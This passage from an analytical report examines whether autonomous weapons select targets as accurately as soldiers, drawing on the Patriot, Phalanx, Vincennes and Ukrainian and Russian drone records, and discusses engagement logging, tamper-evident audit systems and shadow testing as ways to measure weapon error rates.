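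Cummings proposes two layers of certification. First, a senior commander certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. Second, the developer and the armed forces show, through objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and engage the target with "better than human odds". For targets that appear or move during a mission, the weapon would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances, including at responding to unexpected events. Cummings would also end the protection from liability that American weapons makers have when their products cause accidents on the battlefield. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed certification.

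Cummings's example of a weapon that already passes is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which she says hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot can. But people choose the targets for a Tomahawk used this way, so its accuracy is evidence of how well it navigates, not of how well it would choose targets. In her other case, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. Planners using faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, so a more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy.

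For weapons that do choose targets, Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that nobody in military or civilian life knew how to certify that a machine was better than people at a complex task where mistakes kill. Waymo has since gone a long way towards showing this for city driving, but it gathered its evidence after release, and Cummings wants to know before. Her proposal also needs a human error rate for the same task. Armies could measure one on a range for telling tanks from buses, but they don't have one for identifying fighters hiding among civilians. A weapon that passed could also stop being better than soldiers once the enemy had studied it.

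Her call for strict international standards puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapon, and liability would give manufacturers a financial reason to look for faults. Neither the standards nor a body to apply them exists yet. If each state certified its own weapons, it would be judging weapons it wanted to use, and in wartime it would be under great pressure to approve them.

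## What the record of weapons already in use shows

Cummings wants armies to prove, before they use a weapon, that it chooses targets well. Other defenders of autonomous weapons answer that much of the proof already exists, because since the Second World War armed forces have used weapons that find their own targets.

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues that weapons with autonomous functions have worked "safely and reliably in combat for eight decades". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, published his paper, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, in 2021. Work begins with Fido, a torpedo that aircraft first dropped on German submarines in May 1943. It used underwater microphones to steer towards the sound of its target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American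 aircraft dropped canisters that each released 40 small "skeets", and each skeet searched for an armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors.

Many navies also use Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy describes it as able to search for a target, evaluate it, fire and check the result by itself (quoted in Saxon, 2016, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*). Saxon also cites an estimate that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that work like this under human supervision. A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that if these systems often attacked the wrong things, somebody would have noticed by now.

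In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review), Nathan Wood points out that rifles, grenades and bombs cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian at all, so he considers it a significant achievement that some weapons now sometimes can. Work adds that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. He also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications.

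The comparison with bombs is fair but limited, because a pilot or planner chooses the bomb's target. Testing whether an autonomous weapon chooses targets as well as soldiers do means comparing it with that person. If a guided torpedo hits more submarines than an unguided one, that shows it steers better, but not that it chooses targets as well as a person would.

### Who chose the target

A person chose the target for most of the weapons in Work's history. Someone had to find a submarine before dropping Fido, or a group of vehicles before releasing the skeets. Work notes that the Pentagon classifies such weapons as semi-autonomous.

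He also describes three American weapons that searched for targets themselves. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a deep-water mine that ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile could search for a ship that had moved since launch, but the Navy never used it in combat. LOCAAS, a small flying munition, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but Pentagon leaders worried about unintended engagements and never fielded it.

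Work rightly cites LOCAAS as evidence that the US military is careful. But that care also keeps the weapons most likely to make mistakes out of the combat record. Eight decades of experience with weapons that cautious officials allowed is therefore little help in judging one they would have rejected.

The remaining weapons are those that seek out radars, such as the Harpy, and defensive systems such as Phalanx and the Patriot missile. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship USS Missouri, and in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Two accidents may be very few for a gun that so many ships carry. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often Phalanx guns have fired, and how often they have tracked a friendly aircraft and held fire.

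Neither Work nor Wood gives an error rate for any weapon. Wood mainly wants to answer critics who say that these weapons cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, and he doesn't need an error rate for that, because a single weapon that does so in a single setting is enough to refute them. But whether the weapons choose targets as well as soldiers do depends on how often each makes errors, which examples of success can't establish.

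### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Anti-missile systems attack whatever their software or crew classifies as a missile, though Wood writes that the objects they attack "can, by definition, only be hostile". Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, could select and engage targets in its automatic mode while its operators watched. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent about ten months studying how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

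Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. The dead were Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, and Nathan White, the Navy pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

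In a third case, a Patriot battery south of Najaf was preparing to fire at an American F-16 when the pilot fired first and disabled the battery's radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt. A count of Patriot's wrongful attacks would leave this case out, although only the pilot's quick reaction may have prevented another attack.

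The error rate depends heavily on what we count.

| What we count | Errors | Total | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% | 2–52% |
| Engagements and the F-16 case | 3 | 12 | 25% | 5–57% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% | 0.001–0.02% |

The first row is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly. The last row is roughly the risk to a friendly aircraft on each flight, though many flights never came near a Patriot. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The imaginary system that screened a crowd also had few real targets among many people who were not combatants.

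The total of 11 is the sum of nine missiles and two aircraft, since the Board gives no total of its own. A count by volley could be higher, because one of the briefings the Board heard covered "Volleys 2-15".

An interval from 2 to 52 percent is almost useless for judging parity. If the true error rate had been only 5 percent, the chance of two or more wrongful engagements out of 11 would still have been about one in ten. Even if Patriot had fired only at the nine missiles, the clean-record formula would have ruled out only error rates above 28 percent. These calculations also treat the engagements as independent, which makes the record look more informative than it is, because the batteries shared software, training and procedures.

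### Why Patriot fired, and who made the mistake

The Defense Science Board identified three main problems. Coalition aircraft carried equipment meant to identify them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but the system performed very poorly. Batteries also received little information from other radars and command posts, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, the designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to think. Its operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

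British investigators found a similar mixture of causes for the loss of the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they suspected a power failure had disabled the aircraft's identification equipment without the crew knowing, but also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement and the training of its operators. The battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. The phrase apparently means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, so it isn't evidence that the machine fired by itself. According to an Australian Army analysis on The Cove, the army's professional education site, no single cause explains the accident.

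A military investigation blamed operators, including those at two Patriot batteries, for the loss of the F/A-18, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Anyone comparing machines with soldiers would have to decide whose errors these were, because the software misclassified the aircraft, people accepted its classification, and other people had trained them to accept it. The Board says that there is often too little data to determine the exact causes. Yet in these accidents the victims belonged to the attackers' own side, everyone knew within hours what Patriot had hit, and several official teams investigated. Investigators of a strike on an enemy's civilians would usually have much less to go on.

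According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and there were more simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002. The Board says the identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. In early 2003, these exercises were a better guide to how Patriot would treat friendly aircraft than its combat record, which dated mainly from the 1991 Gulf War.

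The record of missed targets is incomplete too. An Army history repeated the claim that Patriot destroyed every missile it engaged. But the history did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Some may have been heading for empty desert, in which case not engaging them was correct.

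A more recent accident shows how much the comparison between machines and soldiers can depend on one investigation. On 1 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. The crews survived. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The three errors would count against machines if a Patriot in automatic mode shot the planes down, but against people if a pilot did.

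### What a hit means in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more engagements than all these older weapons combined, and one figure from it looks like strong evidence for autonomous weapons. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

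These drones are mostly small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. They often fail because jamming cuts the radio link, a hill blocks the signal, or the picture arrives seconds late. With the newer equipment, the pilot finds a target and locks onto it, and the drone then steers itself for the last part of the flight. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, the drone keeps flying toward the target.

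Bondar's figures come from interviews. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but some of the companies sell the equipment, and the report doesn't say how many strikes anyone counted or over what period. Pilots also gave Bondar a different baseline, saying that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. The success rate with the equipment may be only double that of the skilled pilots. The improvement is probably real and large, since the equipment removes a well-known cause of failure, but the figures aren't reliable enough to establish its exact size.

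A "hit" is also defined loosely. The drone has to strike within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the explosion would destroy it.

More importantly, the hit rate doesn't measure how well targets are chosen, because the pilot has already chosen the target. If the pilot mistakes a farmer's van for an army one and the drone hits it, the strike counts as a success, while a drone that crashes in a field because of jamming counts as a failure, although it harmed nobody. If pilots send out 2,000 drones and aim 100 of them at civilian vehicles by mistake, they hit 15 civilian vehicles at a 15 percent hit rate and 75 at a 75 percent hit rate. In both cases, 5 percent of the vehicles they hit are civilian, because the pilots are equally good at choosing targets. They might also launch fewer drones at the higher hit rate, since Bondar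 reports that one or two can now do the work of eight or nine, so civilian deaths could rise or fall.

### The 2026 figures

The office of the President of Ukraine said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that every strike was recorded. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since announced more than 800,000 verified targets for 2026, according to Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026). Units earn points for their strikes and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment.

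This video-based system gives units a good reason to prove that they hit something, but no reason to report that they hit the wrong thing. Fedorov's figure counts enemy targets, so it would not include a strike on a civilian car. It also combines hits by drones that people steer all the way with hits by drones that steer themselves.

The Hornet, the drone that led Russian troops to paint stripes on their trucks, comes closer to an autonomous weapon. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The source did not say how many hit their targets or how many attacks were mistakes. It is also unclear how often the software chose the target, and RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, calls such drones semi-autonomous. If investigators had checked 10,000 engagements and found no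 wrongful attack, they could have ruled out an error rate above 0.03 percent.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. Trench Art, which covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI for the final approach to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. The record of machines that choose targets is therefore still small, and it is hard to distinguish from the rapidly growing record of machines that only steer.

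### Russia's V2U

The best candidate for a fully autonomous attack drone in regular use is the V2U, a Russian aircraft with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated claims about its abilities cautiously because they came from Ukraine. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) has since provided stronger evidence. It reports that V2Us intercepted by Ukrainian forces in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. The later drones carried a powerful Nvidia computer and reportedly ran an image-recognition program.

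The V2U has no modem, so an operator can't approve its attacks during flight. Together with its computer and software, this makes it likely that the drone selects targets itself, as Bondar also judges. It isn't proof, because the drone could be flying to a place that someone chose before launch. Analysts have argued for years over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating fighters by itself in Libya. Its manufacturer denies that it did, as Just Security notes.

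In May 2025 seven V2U drones circled over the town of Velykyi Burluk and then reportedly dived at cars and people in the marketplace, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Bondar describes what seems to be the same attack and says the drones left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians. But V2Us still had modems then, so an operator may have been in contact with them. And unless somebody recovered the mission plan, observers could only guess that the drones had departed from it.

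In a second, more recent case, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the Russian news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times report, an experimental AI system had guided the drone entirely.

These attacks are serious evidence that such drones kill civilians, but we can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody outside Russia knows how many V2Us its forces have launched or how many hit soldiers. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a drone that strikes a market than about one that strikes a trench. Public reports about the V2U mostly describe mistakes, while Ukraine's official totals leave mistakes out, so we can't use either source to correct the other.

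It's also hard to say what kind of error the V2U makes. According to Bondar, its software detects vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without identifying what they are. Such a drone could not distinguish a shopper's car from an officer's. If its users know this and send it over a town anyway, the resulting deadly attacks are still wrongful, but the main fault lies in the decision to launch it there. To test whether the V2U chooses targets as well as soldiers do, one would have to compare V2Us with Russian pilots flying ordinary drones over the same town.

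### From old weapons to new ones

The record of older weapons supports some confidence in similar weapons. A mine that detects submarines by sound in deep water will hardly ever encounter a civilian object, and armoured vehicles are easier to identify by heat and shape than fighters in a street are by camera. The record does not support the same confidence in a drone over a town.

The methods of recognition and supervision differ. Work explains that the American search weapons compared what they detected with a library of approved targets and did not attack if nothing matched, whereas a standard image classifier gives some answer for any picture. Operators can take control of Patriot and similar systems if friendly aircraft appear, so their record reflects the performance of weapon and crew together, but nobody can take control of a drone that has no radio.

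The same weapon can perform differently when the sky is crowded. Patriot worked as its designers intended against missiles in a nearly empty sky, but failed when it had to operate among thousands of friendly flights. Since its record didn't hold even for the same weapon in a different setting, a missile battery's record can't show how well a drone that attacks trucks will perform.

A lack of reported accidents is also weak evidence. An air force knows at once when it loses a jet, but if a skeet destroys a farmer's tractor, the farmer may never learn what hit it and may have nobody to tell. If only one wrongful attack in five became public, a weapon that had made three would have about a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of none of them being publicly known.

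### What a combat record could support

A good enough record could show that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as soldiers do, but only in the conditions the record covers. If a navy's Phalanx guns had fired 600 times in the open sea, with an operator watching and no friendly aircraft nearby, and had never hit anything but missiles, that would rule out a rate of wrongful engagements above about 0.5 percent. If human gunners doing the same job made more mistakes than that, the navy could reasonably claim that those guns, with that software, did as well as people in those waters, but not that they would do as well in a harbour beside an airport.

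A weapon's record would not automatically apply to a new version either. After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, which meant changing its software, displays and training. To the extent that the Army made those changes, the figures from Iraq describe an earlier version, and the new one started with hardly any combat record.

To extend a record, armies would have to count not only shots but also how many friendly or civilian objects the weapon detected, how many it labelled as targets, and how often an operator stopped it from firing. The operator's interventions are especially useful to count, because each justified one is an error that the weapon would have made alone. For Patriot, the Board could say only that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions.

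A random sample of attacks would be enough to estimate how often they are wrongful. If an independent team drew 300 of the 10,000 Hornet strikes at random, established what each drone had hit, and found two wrongful attacks, the true rate would probably lie between 0.1 and 2.4 percent. The team could not estimate this rate from a selection of the army's best videos.

The team would then need the same information about human pilots. Ukraine is an unusually good place to get it, since pilots and AI-guided drones attack the same kinds of vehicle there, sometimes on the same roads and in the same month. If pilots wrongly attacked 2 percent of the civilian vehicles they encountered and the machines 1 percent, about 1,800 encounters for each would probably be enough to detect the difference. At the rate Janes reported, Ukraine launches 1,800 Hornets in less than three weeks, and each may pass many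 civilian vehicles. But investigators can't visit roads behind Russian lines, so they would have to work mostly from the drones' recordings.

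## Recording engagements so that errors can be checked

Investigators who can't reach the site of a strike need a good recording of it, and autonomous weapons seem better able than soldiers to provide one. An autonomous weapon can keep an engagement log, a record of what it sensed, computed and did during an attack. A rifleman usually has to rely on memory, and has good reason to remember the shot as justified.

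Even honest soldiers remember combat badly. Heller describes an experiment in which naval air-defence officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six simulations. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions, and recalled more of it. Experienced officers did this as much as trainees. In another study, simulated combat without sleep impaired the mental abilities of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, including short-term memory, more than alcohol would have.

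### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft's position, height, speed and identification signals second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these data with the crew's testimony.

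| What crew members remembered | What the ship recorded |
|---|---|
| 9,000 feet at 20 nautical miles | The same |
| 7,700 feet at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet |
| 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots, shortly before launch | 12,000 feet and climbing at 380 knots |
| 7,000 feet when the missiles hit | 13,500 feet |
| An identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send |

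The first two memories belong to the same air controller, who remembered correctly what happened at 20 miles but not at 15. Another sailor remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The recordings established that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off. Time's *blaming men not machines* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the public it was descending at 7,500 feet. The tapes also showed that the crew was confused. One sailor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because an officer hadn't completed the authorisation.

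They did not settle why crew members reported a descent. The petty officer who reported it most insistently had a display that should have shown the aircraft climbing. Investigators suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to his belief that the aircraft was an F-14, or that he had read out the range and others had mistaken it for the altitude.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The ship had given the airliner a new track number, and its old one, 4474, now belonged to another aircraft. When the captain asked about 4474, he received an accurate report about that other aircraft, which was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 timeline is consistent with this. It lists track 4474 reappearing about 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots, and someone on the Vincennes selecting it for five seconds. Investigators had found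 that no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number, but the captain could still have asked about the old one.

Better recordings might have shown which of these explanations was right. Investigators could not recover the captain's actions at his console, and the list of recorded voice channels doesn't include the internal circuit on which the crew passed reports of the descent. The investigators had to rely on the same fallible memories for much of what people said to each other.

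The two officers who reviewed the investigation also disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. A complete recording would not have resolved their disagreement, because it couldn't show what the captain would have done without the report.

The ship's data also could not establish that the aircraft was an airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The Navy first reported that it had shot down an F-14, then learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

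### What a weapon should record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, outputs, outcomes and the plans that an agent rejected. Applied to a weapon, that suggests a log like this:

| What to store | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether a bus was visible, or hidden by smoke |
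| Software version and settings | Which program made the choice, and how sure it had to be before firing |
| Scores for each possible label | Whether "bus" came a close second to "armoured vehicle" |
| Operator commands | Whether a person chose the target, approved it or tried to stop the attack |
| Time and place | Which reported strike the log belongs to, and whether the weapon was inside its approved area |
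| Aftermath | What the weapon hit, and who was there |
| Cases in which it held fire | How many protected people and objects it correctly left alone |

The last row is easy to neglect because nobody investigates an attack that didn't happen, but calculating an error rate per encounter requires it.

A classifier's score doesn't show why a weapon fired. If the classifier learned to recognise tanks by the sand beneath them, the log might contain a score of 97 percent for "tank" and nothing about sand. But engineers can rerun the software on the same picture with the sand changed to grass and see whether the score falls. For this they need the exact input and program, and any random numbers the program used. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes an auditing system for groups of AI agents, includes fields for identifying the model and its random numbers. Being able to rerun a decision is a bigger advantage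 over soldiers than having a video, because nobody can put a soldier back into the same moment with one detail changed.

Video of an engagement is much easier to store than to send over a weak radio link. A thermal camera that produces 30 uncompressed images a second, each with 640 by 512 pixels and two bytes per pixel, generates about 35 gigabytes in half an hour, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Compressing the video would make it easier to send but can remove details that affected the classifier's decision.

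### Sealing the log so that nobody can rewrite it

An army that has killed civilians by mistake may be tempted to alter the log. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way for outsiders to detect such changes without seeing military secrets during a war. They wanted a treaty banning most autonomous weapons, and designed the system to prove that a person had controlled each attack by a remotely operated weapon.

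Their system depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The system works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a computer takes the part of this record from just before the target's selection up to the order, and calculates its hash.
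3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to inspection, stores the hash and the time. The state keeps the record itself.
4. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which also stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The order must have come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes still work.
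6. Later, the inspectors ask for the records of particular attacks and calculate the hashes again. If a new hash differs from the stored one, the record has changed.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests that inspectors wait perhaps a few months, and probably not much more than a year, before requesting the records. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. The same system could seal an autonomous weapon's images, scores and software version, so inspectors could check accuracy as well as human control. However, the army might have replaced the software several times before inspectors saw the records.

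The technique is well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that secure audit logs are older than current AI systems, but that logging alone doesn't amount to oversight. Sealed logs can also protect armies from false accusations. *AUDITA* describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign their messages and witnesses audit the logs, so a computer that behaved correctly can always disprove a false accusation. Similarly, an army accused of bombing a bus could use a sealed log to show that its drone was elsewhere.

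A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since someone sealed it. If an army fed false images into the recorder, the system would seal those too. An army could also leave the recorder off. Numbering the attacks and including each hash in the calculation of the next would show if someone later removed a record from the middle of the series, but not if an attack was never recorded. Altmann suggests that inspectors also gather information from witnesses and the internet, and acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating.

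Inspectors wouldn't have to check every record. If an army had altered 5 percent of its records, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered record. But if the army could excuse a missing record by calling it lost, it could withhold the embarrassing ones. Inspectors should therefore report how many records are missing as well as how many of the others match.

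### Letting the machine choose without firing

Recording also makes it possible to test a machine in a real war before it controls a weapon. In shadow operation, the software runs during real missions and records its choices, but people decide what to attack. The software isn't connected to the trigger, so its mistakes can't kill anyone. For example, while a pilot flies an armed drone along a road, the software receives the same video and records whether it would have attacked each vehicle.

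Since the pilot and the machine judge the same vehicles, testers can use the paired comparison described earlier, which uses only the cases where the two disagree. The pilots are also doing their real job, with the fatigue and time pressure missing from laboratory tests.

The pilot must not see the machine's choices, because a pilot who did might adopt its mistakes, making the two look more alike than they are. Heller cites research showing that people tend to trust automated systems too readily, that expertise doesn't protect them, and that warnings don't solve the problem.

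The main limit is that investigators cannot observe the outcome of a choice nobody carried out. Suppose the pilots and the machine disagree about 100 vehicles. The pilots attacked 60 that the machine would have spared, and investigators find that 12 of these were civilian. The pilots let the other 40 drive away, which the machine would have attacked. Investigators follow these 40 and establish that 8 were civilian and 17 military, but they lose track of the remaining 15.

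The pilots therefore made 12 wrongful attacks that the machine would have avoided. The machine would have made between 8 and 23 that the pilots avoided, depending on the vehicles that got away. The machine could be better or worse than the pilots, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not show which.

The pilot also decides where the camera points. A pilot who is unsure about a truck may fly closer, giving the software a view it might not have sought by itself. Testers could judge the software by the first moment it would have fired, before the pilot moved in, but they still couldn't see what it would have encountered on a route it chose itself.

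An army can reduce the problem of missing outcomes by running the software on footage of roads on its own side of the front, where vehicles are much easier to identify. If the software would have attacked 30 of 10,000 known civilian vehicles there, its false positive rate on those roads is 0.3 percent, and nobody has to search for wreckage. Pilots could judge the same footage, mixed with footage of military vehicles. The result might not hold on the enemy's side, where the roads, vehicles and drivers' behaviour may differ.

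### When the recorder doesn't survive

Many of the drones whose logs would be most useful explode on impact. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before impact, and that the station calculate the hashes. This requires a working radio link, but jamming often cuts the link, and the later V2Us had no modem at all. Unless a second drone is watching or someone recovers a memory card from the wreck, the record of the last and most important seconds is lost.

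The unrecorded attacks are unlikely to be a random sample, because jamming, smoke and bad weather can both prevent a recording and cause a mistake. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks with autonomous drones and has usable recordings of 7,000. Investigators find that 70 of those, or 1 percent, were wrongful. If soldiers make wrongful attacks 2 percent of the time, the drones seem to make them half as often. But if 5 percent of the 3,000 unrecorded attacks were wrongful, that adds another 150, and the drones' true rate is 2.2 percent.

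Such gaps are hard to interpret. For example, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone forces' daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog. The totals alone can't show whether the drones hit fewer soldiers or the cameras confirmed fewer of the hits.

Even a perfect recording contains only what the weapon's sensors detected, so investigators can't tell from it whether a man on his phone was a mortar spotter. They would still need evidence from outside the weapon. The Navy, for example, learned from an airport, where a flight had not arrived, that the USS Vincennes had shot down an airliner.

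### Soldiers and pilots can have recorders too

Comparing a machine's log with a soldier's memory is often unfair to the soldier, because armed forces can record people's engagements too, as they did on the Vincennes, where people made every decision. Altmann notes that armed forces routinely record attacks by remotely controlled weapons. Infantry can wear cameras, though a helmet camera may miss what the soldier glimpsed or heard. A machine has a log only if someone fits a recorder and switches it on, and most Patriot batteries fought the 1991 Gulf War without one.

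Ukraine already records pilots on a large scale. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that DELTA, the army's digital system for following the battle, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. An AI platform called Avengers automatically detects enemy objects in them. If Ukraine stored these detections beside the pilots' choices, it would have some of the data needed for a shadow comparison, but not all of it, because detecting a truck is different from deciding to attack it. Ukraine would also have to hide the detections from the pilots being compared.

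Even when a pilot's screen is recorded, an autonomous weapon still has the advantage that engineers can rerun its decision. The video contains everything the pilot could have seen on the screen, but not what the pilot noticed or believed.

### Two million confirmed hits

Ukrainian units log their strikes in DELTA, and Brave1's specialists verify them before the units earn points. On 19 November 2026 the defence ministry announced that drones had hit more than 2 million targets since January, well over twice the total for 2025. They hit more than 257,000 in October, about two and a half times as many as in January, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026).

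Like the earlier totals, these figures document hits much better than errors. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists only categories of enemy targets, such as troops, air defences, vehicles, motorcycles and command posts.

The published figures don't show when a pilot has hit the wrong target. Suppose a pilot mistakes a farmer's van for an army van, destroys it and submits the video. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, the strike counts as a success. If the reviewer notices the mistake, the unit presumably gets no points and the strike is left out of the total.

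Ukraine could make these recordings much more useful by keeping the rejected videos, with the reasons for rejecting them, and by requiring a recording of every launch. It could also award some points for any complete recording, whatever the drone hit, because units that lost points for admitting mistakes would soon stop admitting them. Comparing the number of launches with the number of recordings would then show how many recordings were missing. The ministry would still decide who could see the recordings, and so far it has published mostly totals.

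## Judging accuracy claims made under wartime secrecy

People outside an army usually learn how accurate a weapon is from an official announcement or a leak. Officials may keep the records behind their figures secret, as Ukraine's defence ministry largely does with its totals, and leaked figures often come with no explanation of how they were calculated. Either kind of figure can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Outsiders made their most thorough attempt to check one after the 1991 Gulf War, when the US Army said its Patriot missiles had shot down nearly all the Iraqi Scud missiles they engaged.

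### Patriot's shrinking success rate

The early claims come from Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* Most of the later ones come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists.

| Source of the figure | Scuds stopped, as a share of those engaged |
|---|---|
| General Norman Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 |
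| President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 |
| Army, March 1991 | 96% |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% |
| Cases in which the Army had "high confidence", April 1992 | 25% |
| Cases with strong evidence, September 1992 | 9% |

The final figure of 59 percent was 26 of about 44 engagements. In four of the 26, the Army believed that Patriot had only pushed the warhead off course or weakened its explosion.

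The 9 percent in the last row, about four Scuds, comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO considered a case strong if, for example, someone had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. Patriot may have destroyed other Scuds without leaving such evidence, so the 9 percent isn't a success rate. GAO concluded that the data needed to measure Patriot's performance did not exist.

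### Where the Army's figures came from

A Patriot attacks a Scud by exploding nearby and spraying metal pellets, which are likely to destroy the warhead only from within about 5 to 10 metres. The system's computer recorded a probable kill when a Patriot exploded where the computer had predicted the Scud would be. But Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system would still record a kill if the missile exploded at up to six times the required distance.

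The Army also used reports from the ground. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Davis (1992) examined the two documents behind an Army claim of about 70 percent. One was a spreadsheet of information gathered by telephone. In several cases, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The official responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never intended it as an analysis of performance.

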